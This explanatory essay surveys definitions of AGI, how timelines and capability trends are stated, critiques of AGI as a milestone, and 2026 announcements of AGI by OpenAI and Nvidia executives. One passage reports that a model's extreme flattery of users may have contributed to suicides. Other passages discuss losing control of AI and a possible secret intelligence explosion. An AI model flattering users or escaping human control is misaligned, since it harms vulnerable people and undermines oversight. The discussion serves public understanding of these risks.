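# AGI timelines, and whether the label "AGI" matters more than the direction of AI progress

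## What AGI, a timeline and a capability trend mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Many of the largest AI companies want to build it, and people who follow the field publish forecasts, called timelines, of when someone will succeed. These range from a year or two to many decades, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they use "AGI" to mean quite different things.

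In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), George Musser wrote that AI had reached AGI years earlier by some older definitions and still lacked essential faculties by others. That month, senior executives at OpenAI and Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived without naming a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Some researchers would rather drop the AGI threshold and watch capability trends, meaning changes over time in what AI systems can measurably do. Others think the term “AGI” still refers to an event that deserves its own name.

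### Origin of the word

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, did not know of that paper when he suggested the same term to the researcher Ben Goertzel in 2001 (some accounts say 2002). Goertzel wanted a title for a book about the old ambition of building thinking machines, at a time when most AI programs did one job each. The book, published in 2007, describes systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve ones they did not know about when they were made. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces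 both Gubrud's and Legg's uses of the term.

Legg meant "AGI" as the name of a field of study. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he recalls that people online took up the term and very soon asked when AGI would arrive. They were now using it to name a thing rather than a field, and that use needed a definition, which nobody had fixed. Some people who expected AGI to transform society then made that transformation part of the definition. Legg now thinks that leaving the word undefined was perhaps a mistake.

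### The main definitions

A machine can be broad without being good, and good without being broad. A pocket calculator beats everyone at a tiny range of tasks, while the first large language models would attempt almost anything and did much of it badly. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, turned this into a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones. The other ranks performance against adults who have the relevant skill:

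- "Emerging": equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- "Competent": at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- "Expert": at least the 90th percentile
- "Exceptional": at least the 99th percentile
- "Superhuman": better than every human

A general system gets a rating when it reaches that level on most non-physical tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI" and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, "Superhuman Narrow AI". They judged that "Competent AGI" best matches what most earlier authors had meant by "AGI".

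They put Legg's definition there too. On the Google DeepMind podcast, Legg defined "minimal AGI" as an AI that can do at least the thinking tasks an ordinary person can do. His proposed test has two phases. The system first takes a large battery of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure rules it out. If it passes, a team with full access to its inner workings gets a month or two to look for any thinking task that people can typically do and the system cannot. If the team finds none, Legg would call the system AGI for most practical purposes. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that can do the whole range of what human minds can do, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies.

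The OpenAI charter of 2018 defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues place this higher on their grid, at "Exceptional AGI", and object that some abilities we associate with intelligence have no clear price. The word "most" is also vague, since one could count hours, wages or occupations. An older proposal by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, quoted in the essay *agi (disambiguation)*, sets no threshold and measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

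Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from the tests psychologists give to people. For them AGI is AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of thinking skills. They divide those skills into ten, each worth 10% of a total score:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
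- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) got 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) got 57%. The score does not predict how many jobs AI will automate, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave economic measurement to others.

François Chollet objects to defining intelligence by counting skills, which he sees as its output. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, how much it has practiced and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. On this view, a program that plays a game well after ten practice rounds is more intelligent than one that needs ten million rounds to play equally well, provided both started with similar knowledge. The definition makes intelligence a matter of degree and sets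 no threshold for AGI, though Chollet wants general AI benchmarked against human intelligence. Success would presumably mean learning unfamiliar tasks with about as little practice as a person needs.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term "AGI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes instead of "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks alone. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This bar is far above Legg's, since most people would fail it.

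### One system, several verdicts

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. System X proves research-level theorems. On nearly every other thinking task, it performs like a typical skilled adult, as long as the instructions contain everything it needs. But it learns nothing at work, so a colleague who corrects it on Monday has to make the same correction on Tuesday. GPT-5 had a rougher version of this profile. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

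| Definition | Human yardstick | Verdict on System X |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | People doing paid work | Unclear: it depends on how much paid work employers can cut into fully specified tasks |
| Minimal AGI | Typical people | Fails, because typical people learn on the job |
| Competent AGI | The median skilled adult | Passes on "most" tasks, fails if learning new skills is compulsory |
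| AGI score of 100% | A well-educated adult | Fails, with 90% at the very best |
| Efficiency at learning skills | Human learners | Scores low, however good its proofs |
| Powerful AI | Nobel Prize winners | Fails, because it is outstanding in one field only |

The verdict on System X can differ even among papers that share an author. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which System X is. Legg co-wrote that paper, but System X fails his own test for minimal AGI because that test, unlike the paper's definition, doesn't allow a gap. Morris and colleagues, who also include Legg, fall awkwardly between the two because they require competence on "most" tasks but also treat the ability to learn new ones as a prerequisite for generality.

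Amodei's list does not explicitly require learning on the job. If System X were as strong in biology, engineering and writing as it is in mathematics, it would come close to "powerful AI" even if it still could not form lasting memories, although it might struggle with work lasting weeks. A total score can also mislead. At 90%, System X would tie with a system that earned nine points out of ten on every ability, but an employer would probably prefer the second system.

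Whether a system counts as AGI can also depend on whether its tools are tested with it. If engineers gave System X a searchable notebook, it could look up Monday's correction on Tuesday. Burnell and colleagues, who propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that this is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition based on human psychological tests also leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. So two examiners could agree on every measurement of System X and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

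### Capability, use and social change

Forecasters also have to choose which event they are dating. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, separate three:

- **Capability:** a system that can do the work exists for the first time, probably inside the company that made it.
- **Deployment:** people build that capability into widely used products and ways of working.
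- **Social change:** the effects on productivity, jobs, security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Minimal AGI and the levels on the grid are defined by capability alone. "Transformative AI", a rival term from the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, is defined by social change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The charter's wording is harder to classify, because a machine might be able to outperform people at work that law or custom reserves for humans. Morris and colleagues argue that the ability to do the work should be enough. Legg does not expect minimal AGI to revolutionise the world by itself, because it would match a typical person rather than an Einstein.

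It is unclear how long the gaps will last. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. That is good evidence about the speed of deployment but weak evidence about productivity, because opening an account is much easier than reorganising a factory. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might shorten the gaps by helping to deploy itself.

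### What a timeline states

A complete timeline gives the probability that an event will have happened by each date. If T is the year it happens, the forecast is the curve F(t) = P(T ≤ t), and the median is the year the curve reaches 50%. Legg's estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 is one point on such a curve. He expects full AGI three to six years after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In September 2026 he still held to the 2028 estimate but called it premature to declare AGI achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

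A median leaves out much of a forecast. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 95% by 2040, while Ben gives it 30% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 70% by 2060. Both have a median of 2035, but Ben's forecast implies six times the risk of a government being caught unprepared by 2030. Ben's forecast also has no finite average date, because he gives a 20% chance that AGI never arrives. A survey's median leaves out even more, because it is only the middle answer from a group whose estimates may be decades apart.

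Some forecasts depend on a condition. Amodei wrote that AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years "if the exponential continues", and said that this was not certain. To get an overall probability from such a forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely the condition is. Suppose the chance of AGI by some date is 80% if investment keeps growing and 20% if it stalls, and that growth has a 70% chance of continuing. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, so quoting only the 80% would overstate it.

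No single outcome can refute a 50% forecast. Judging a forecaster takes many predictions whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no such record yet. Forecasting websites also need questions with checkable answers, so they replace AGI with narrower criteria. A system can usually meet these criteria before it would count as AGI, so the websites' forecast dates are probably earlier than they would be for AGI itself.

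### What a trend states

A trend tracks a measured quantity over time, such as a test score, the length of task an AI system can complete, or the computing power used in training. If the quantity grows by a constant factor g each year, its value after t years is y(t) = y₀ × gᵗ, where y₀ is the value today. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line whose slope determines the doubling time, log 2 / log g. The measurements cover only the past, so any extrapolation assumes that the slope will hold.

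Genewein and colleagues calculate the growth of "effective compute" from three trends over the past decade. Each year, hardware has delivered about 1.5 times more computing per dollar, spending on computing has grown about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. If spending stopped growing now but the other two trends held, the yearly multiplier would be 4.5 and the ten-year total about 3.4 million, roughly 3,000 times less. They warn that with this kind of growth, the margins of error widen so fast that a median may be of little use for decisions.

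Effective compute is also an input. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, ability rises in a straight line while compute grows exponentially. If ability is proportional to compute, both grow exponentially. If AI begins to speed up AI research substantially, the growth rate itself could rise until a shortage or physical limit slows growth, making the curve S-shaped. These paths can be hard to tell apart early on, when people most want a forecast.

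Turning a capability trend into an AGI timeline requires choosing the level of capability that counts as AGI. The time to reach that threshold is t = log(y*/y₀) / log g, where y* is the threshold, y₀ is today's level and g is the growth factor per year. Suppose some measured ability doubles every six months. A threshold 32 times today's level is five doublings away, or two and a half years. A much stricter definition, at 1,024 times today's level, is ten doublings away, or five years. On a steep exponential, even a large disagreement about the threshold moves the date relatively little, whereas a mistake about the growth rate changes every timeline proportionally. If the ability actually doubles once a year, the two timelines become five and ten years.

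That argument for caring less about definitions works only when the rival definitions describe different levels of the same ability, and learning on the job is a different ability from mathematics. System X could improve at proofs for years, exactly on trend, with no change in its memory, and a chart of its proofs would not show the problem. Someone who asked whether it was AGI might notice the problem at once, or might get six different answers. This raises the questions of whether the label carries information that the trends lack, and whether anyone can trust the trends to hold.

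## The proposal to stop treating AGI as a milestone, and the replies

When OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published on 1 May 2025 in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how AGI can be such a momentous event if it isn't obvious when someone has built it. They argue that a company's announcement of AGI, under any definition, would give businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to do anything differently.

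### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The scientists of the Manhattan Project could be in no doubt that they had succeeded, because a working bomb explodes, and its effects on the war and on world politics soon followed. AGI, they think, will differ on both counts. In steps, the argument is:

1. A milestone is worth planning around if people can tell when someone reaches it and if large effects soon follow.
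2. People will not be able to tell when a company reaches AGI, because no level of capability has any special significance.
3. Large effects will not soon follow, because a technology changes the economy only as people adopt it, and that takes decades.
4. An announcement of AGI is therefore nothing to act on.

The proposal's case that nobody could detect AGI rests on problems with each kind of definition. Definitions based on economic effects, like the one in OpenAI's charter, depend on the world as well as the AI. For example, whether an AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, so laboratory tests of the AI can't settle the question. Definitions based on inner workings, such as true understanding, are hard to apply because those workings are hard to observe. Test scores are easy to read, but using them to define AGI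 rewards companies for building systems that score well, and a system can do that without being very useful.

All this makes it unlikely that anyone could identify the day AGI arrives, but AGI could still be a meaningful concept. Historians can't date the start of the industrial revolution to a particular day either, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people might recognise AGI in retrospect. Their argument is a stronger reason to doubt announcements of AGI than to reject the concept, particularly as AI companies have a great deal of money and prestige at stake in being able to make such an announcement.

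The claim about slow adoption has the best historical support. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy. Annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3%, and was remarkable for how long it lasted. With AI, companies still have to build useful products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to settle the rules. As a task becomes cheap to automate, its value also falls and workers move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. A system that beats humans at the work that is valuable today may therefore not beat them at the work that becomes valuable later. Narayanan and Kapoor make the argument more fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word is not meant to belittle AI.

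But none of the technologies in that record could learn new work by themselves, so people had to do the adapting. If an AI system could learn new work as readily as the employees it displaced, those employees would have nowhere to move to, and the precedents would be a poor guide. The record also concerns productivity, and some harms don't depend on reorganising factories. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose extreme flattery of its users may have played a part in several suicides. It also predicts that the first risks to society as a whole will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. That prediction is a problem both for the diffusion argument and for anyone who plans to start worrying when AGI arrives.

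Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude from slow diffusion that the United States and China are pursuing the wrong goal in their AI race. They argue that knowledge of how to build AI models spreads quickly between countries, so any lead will last only a few months, which matters little in a contest that lasts decades. The country that puts AI to better use will benefit more. This follows if AI's effects do take decades. But if AI sharply accelerated AI research, the leader could use those few months to get further ahead, and the length of the lead would matter much more.

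Narayanan and Kapoor handle the danger of losing control of AI differently, by separating capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, from power, which is what people allow it to access. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes both capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and permissions, such as ordering materials and giving directions to humans. Since people grant the permissions, Narayanan and Kapoor see no level of capability at which people must lose control. They expect companies to have commercial reasons to keep AI under supervision, with regulation to back them up. The distinction is sound, but it makes control depend on whether people will keep refusing permissions that would be profitable to grant.

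The essay makes one large exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, and progress might accelerate without any obvious limit. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen, but they allow that they could be wrong and that it could bring some abrupt effects. They want early-warning systems for it, and they say definitions of AGI would not help, because a company could have AGI and be far from recursive self-improvement, or the reverse.

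### AGI as a research goal

Other critics object less to AGI as a forecast than to AGI as an ambition. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that prevent researchers from choosing good goals:

- **Illusion of Consensus:** people use the same word and assume they want the same thing.
- **Supercharging Bad Science:** a vague concept produces claims that no experiment could refute.
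- **Presuming Value-Neutrality:** researchers present a political or ethical choice as a technical one.
- **Goal Lottery:** money, fashion or luck decides what the field pursues, whatever its merit.
- **Generality Debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- **Normalized Exclusion:** the people whom AI affects, and experts from other fields, get no say in its goals.

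Generality Debt, the least familiar of these, is named after "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts and how it handles tasks absent from its training. An engineer who aims for generality without choosing among these meanings has no way to test for success. The choice is also partly ethical, because each kind of generality serves different people.

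Their remedy is to state goals very specifically, pursue many of them at once, and include more communities and disciplines in choosing them. All six traps exist without talk of AGI, so the case for this remedy depends on such talk making them worse. Researchers also chase high benchmark scores and neglect outside expertise in many projects unrelated to AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer examples and plausible mechanisms for the link to AGI, but they do not compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't, so it is hard to say how much of the trouble would go away if people stopped using the term.

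They also respond to the idea of keeping AGI as the goal but defining it better. They admit that careful definitions can help, and credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding the Illusion of Consensus by bringing the disagreements into the open. Still, they think that people embrace AGI because they want one grand project for the whole field rather than many specific ones, and that the term is now so hyped that no definition could fix it. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is more humane than AGI but hardly more specific, and people disagree at least as much about what counts as a benefit.

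Even if this argument against treating AGI as a goal is entirely correct, it would not affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Seismologists, for example, estimate when earthquakes will occur, even though an earthquake would be a bad goal.

### Whether anyone can define it

Julian Togelius, an AI researcher who wrote a short book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks the term cannot be defined. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) tries a series of definitions and rejects each one. An AI that solves every possible problem is impossible under the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats all others when averaged over every conceivable problem. An AI that is good at human kinds of thinking is a more promising definition, but it doesn't settle whether falling in love, tying shoelaces or making a carbonara would count.

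Togelius considers an economic definition the most defensible: AGI would be a system that can do about 90% of economically important non-physical tasks from a simple prompt, and can compete with an average professional on speed, cost and quality. He then asks which tasks count. If they are the tasks that were important before a new machine arrived, civilisation has already reached AGI several times, because printing presses replaced monks who copied manuscripts and desktop publishing replaced typesetters. If they are the tasks of January 2025, the definition works but will mean something else a year later. If they include every task that ever becomes important, nobody could confirm AGI without waiting decades to see which new tasks emerge.

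The middle option, a dated list of tasks, is better than Togelius allows. Statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods, which they revise as shopping habits change, and few people conclude that inflation can't be defined. A list of tasks could work the same way. The printing press is also a weak precedent, because it took over one occupation, while the economic definition requires a single system that can do nearly all of them. Togelius does establish that a forecast of AGI in the economic sense needs a date for its list of tasks as well as a date for the machine's arrival.

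Togelius also objects to the term for a reason that would hold even if someone found a perfect definition. People who say "AGI will arrive in 2030 and transform medicine" can avoid specifying which abilities would transform which part of medicine. The prediction also suggests that general intelligence is one quantity and that history will divide into a before and an after. Togelius doesn't rule those ideas out, but he wants people to argue for them openly. He thinks people should talk more about AI progress, and in more exact words.

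### Vague borders

Many useful words are vague. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to a region with unclear borders. The direction is clear enough from far away, and the borders start to matter only on approach. A driver leaving Paris for the Alps doesn't need to know where the Alps begin until it's time to decide where to put on the snow chains.

This is a good answer to the claim that a word without a definition is useless. Whether it justifies using the word today depends on how close AI has come to AGI. In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses a similar image, calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, but concludes that the time for the word has passed. A vague term was enough in the early 2000s, when AI programs were still narrow, but today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others.

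Toner's explanation is that AI abilities are jagged, with peaks and gaps like System X's. Had AI improved evenly, from a schoolchild's level to a graduate's, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because progress is jagged, it could meet some definitions years before others. One person can then use "AGI" to mean o3 with a web browser while another means an AI that could run civilisation alone, without either noticing the difference. By late 2026, some executives were announcing AGI and Legg was calling the announcement premature, so the borders in Irving's analogy had plainly begun to matter. By that analogy, loose usage was defensible for twenty years, but there is now a reason to be stricter.

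In online discussions, some people defend a more modest use of "AGI", which is to distinguish companies trying to build general systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from those making specialised products such as image generators. They add that people can use the word and still discuss particular abilities. Both points are fair, but this use is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI is not a milestone, because a company can aim to build general systems without defining when it has succeeded.

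### What the label is meant to warn of

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, offers a stronger defence in *Do we already have AGI?*, a reply to people who in early 2026 called the latest coding systems AGI. He thinks this use of the label plays down what is coming, and calls it "rhetorically deflationary". If people are told that AGI is already here and life goes on much as before, they will conclude that AGI was never a big deal. They may then ignore warnings about a far more capable system with the same name.

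Todd thinks the human level matters because of its effect on labour. An AI with narrower abilities than a person is a tool that makes workers more productive, while an AI that can do almost everything a person can is closer to an additional worker, and its owner can copy it. Some of the copies could do scientific research, including research on AI. He notes that economic growth stayed steady at about 2% a year despite electricity, computers and the internet, whereas a growing population of artificial researchers might raise the growth rate.

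A little arithmetic shows why "almost everything" could differ so much from "a lot". Suppose AI does a share s of the work on a project in practically no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast:

| Share of the work AI does | Speed of the project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from human work |

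The calculation is crude because it leaves out the computing power and experiments that research needs, and assumes that the people do not reorganise. But it shows how one side could be right about the first stretch of automation and the other about the last. While people still do a tenth of the work, no improvement in the AI can speed it up more than tenfold, but that limit disappears once they do none of it.

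Narayanan thinks it won't reach zero. In a note of September 2026, he predicted that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will keep the essential work in between, which is hard to specify. He cites software as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, output would explode and programmers would become obsolete. Many teams have since roughly reached that point, but they ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. On the formula above, a team that ships 1.5 times as fast has saved a third of its working time, even if AI writes every line, so the share of code that AI writes is a bad measure of s. The software case is evidence for a human bottleneck, but it comes from a period when people still chose and supervised the work, and Todd expects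 a true AGI to do both.

Todd is not very attached to the word "AGI" and would rather people named the ability they had in mind. He points out that AI may learn to automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and he put the chance of that happening before 2029 at about 25%. If it did, the event he most wants to warn people about would come before AGI, and people waiting for AGI would be watching for the wrong event.

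### Where the sides meet

In July 2025, several people in this debate attended a workshop in Washington to look for strong disagreements about the near future of AI, and were surprised to find none. Narayanan and Kapoor then wrote an essay with three co-authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, uses "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply.

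All five agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until it approaches strong AGI. As AI automates some parts of research, the remaining parts will limit the overall pace, so progress will speed up without exploding. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the world will not be normal. Such a system would, by definition, be better than people at moving on to the next task, which removes one of the main supports for the diffusion argument. The claim that AGI is not a milestone therefore applies only to weaker definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AGI could change everything if it is defined demandingly enough, but they doubt that such a system will come soon.

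They doubt this because they regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its surroundings, which they think no company could produce in a laboratory by training larger models. It would have to learn from long use in the real world, at the real world's pace. The other three authors, who belong to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think AI will more likely than not automate AI research within the decade. In late 2025 their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Their group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* identifies the main disagreement as whether a loop of self-improvement will begin in the next two to ten years.

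Neither side's argument depends on a sudden jump in ability. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. By that measure, chess programs made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will become very steep but stay smooth, without such a jump. A government that needs three years to pass a law would have much the same trouble with a sudden jump as with a steep, smooth rise.

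The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a steep rise in AI capability in 1965. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". This conclusion also requires each improvement to make the next at least as large. If every unit of improvement leads to r further units, growth continues when r is 1 or more, but levels off at a total of 1/(1 − r) units when r is below 1. The futurist Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In this simple model, that puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, so an initial gain would grow by only 11% to 25% in total. Naam adds in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may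 be doing so too.

"Recursive self-improvement", which some people now use in place of "AGI", is also a vague term. Naam finds it used for anything from AI that makes researchers more productive to AI that improves without human help. Salvaggio, one of the critics who wanted to stop treating AGI as a north star, is suspicious of the new term too. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he asks what the "self" refers to. The term does at least concern a process inside a few companies, which an inspector could examine. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, no AI system disclosed by companies was setting its own research agenda or designing its successor.

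Narayanan, the best-known critic of the AGI milestone, now treats fully closed-loop self-improvement much as others treat AGI. His opponents worry about the same process. He expects no sharp change even if AI automates every task in most office jobs, but he thinks that fully closed-loop self-improvement could upset the balance of control between people and machines. He considers it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power used in training. The joint essay also says that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

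### The view in November 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position when they founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, with Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capable machine and a changed society. Many heads of AI companies take AI's power seriously but dismiss the obstacles. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who put most of their effort into slowing AI down. Others see the obstacles clearly and want to preserve them, treating today's professions and rules as fixed. The three founders take both the power and the obstacles seriously, and think too few other people do.

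Kapoor and colleagues still hold that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI, will limit how fast society changes, but they now treat the obstacles as problems to work on. For example, clinical trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery, so they ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. If reform can shorten these delays, the decades that electricity took are a weaker guide to how long AI will take, which depends partly on what governments choose to do.

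The first question on their 2026 research agenda is how to measure AI self-improvement, a subject that came up in 2025 as a concession late in an essay. Most existing evaluations use tasks whose results a computer can check, and AI has improved rapidly at those. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones, where someone has to judge whether the work was worth doing. AI research involves both kinds. A program can check whether a new training method lowers a model's error, but deciding which methods to try takes judgement. In their first trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the trial with newer models, and Narayanan has said that agents could overcome these weaknesses in the near future.

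## OpenAI's "AGI era" and the tests of that claim

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a company's announcement of AGI would give nobody a reason to act differently. Sixteen months later, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia each announced AGI, three days apart.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

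*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler) reproduces an exchange from The New Stack in which a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes no claim to AGI.

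Brockman had been vaguer still in an interview recorded before the release, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI's founders once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it "hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold. Because this claim covers three models, it is much easier to defend than the headlines about Astra.

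About a week earlier, his colleague Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, put OpenAI 80% of the way there. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) points out that the three executives gave different answers within ten days.

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and promised 400,000 more. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

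Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had arrived, defining it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang left this standard out of his September post. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this would remain hypothetical until someone did it.

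Neither man named a definition or a test in September, although Brockman knew the value of a test. Alan Turing's 1950 paper had inspired him as a young programmer, and in the Stratechery interview he praised Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that people could run.

### Tests proposed since Turing

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, did some of this work for them. On 10 September it published a comparison of Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years, after warning that none of these tests is generally accepted. Astra had recent scores in reasoning, mathematics, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The older proposals ask for rather different things:

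- **Imitation Game** (Turing): hold a typed conversation so well that a judge can't tell the machine from a person.
- **Lovelace Test**: create something that the machine's designers can't account for from its design.
- **Coffee test**, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak: enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.
- **Robot Student Test**: enrol at a university, take the same classes as everyone else and earn a degree.
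- **Employment Test** (Nilsson): do the jobs that people are paid to do.

For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could offer only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra would probably hold a conversation at least as well as those models did, but this is only an inference. The comparison also includes established measures of progress in robotics and driving, such as studies of how often Waymo's driverless cars crash compared with human drivers. OpenAI published no results for Astra in either field.

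How much these gaps matter depends on the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their grid, so a machine that can't make coffee could still be AGI in their sense, although it would fail the coffee test, which is entirely physical. The test resembles a 1970 prediction by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, cited in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight.

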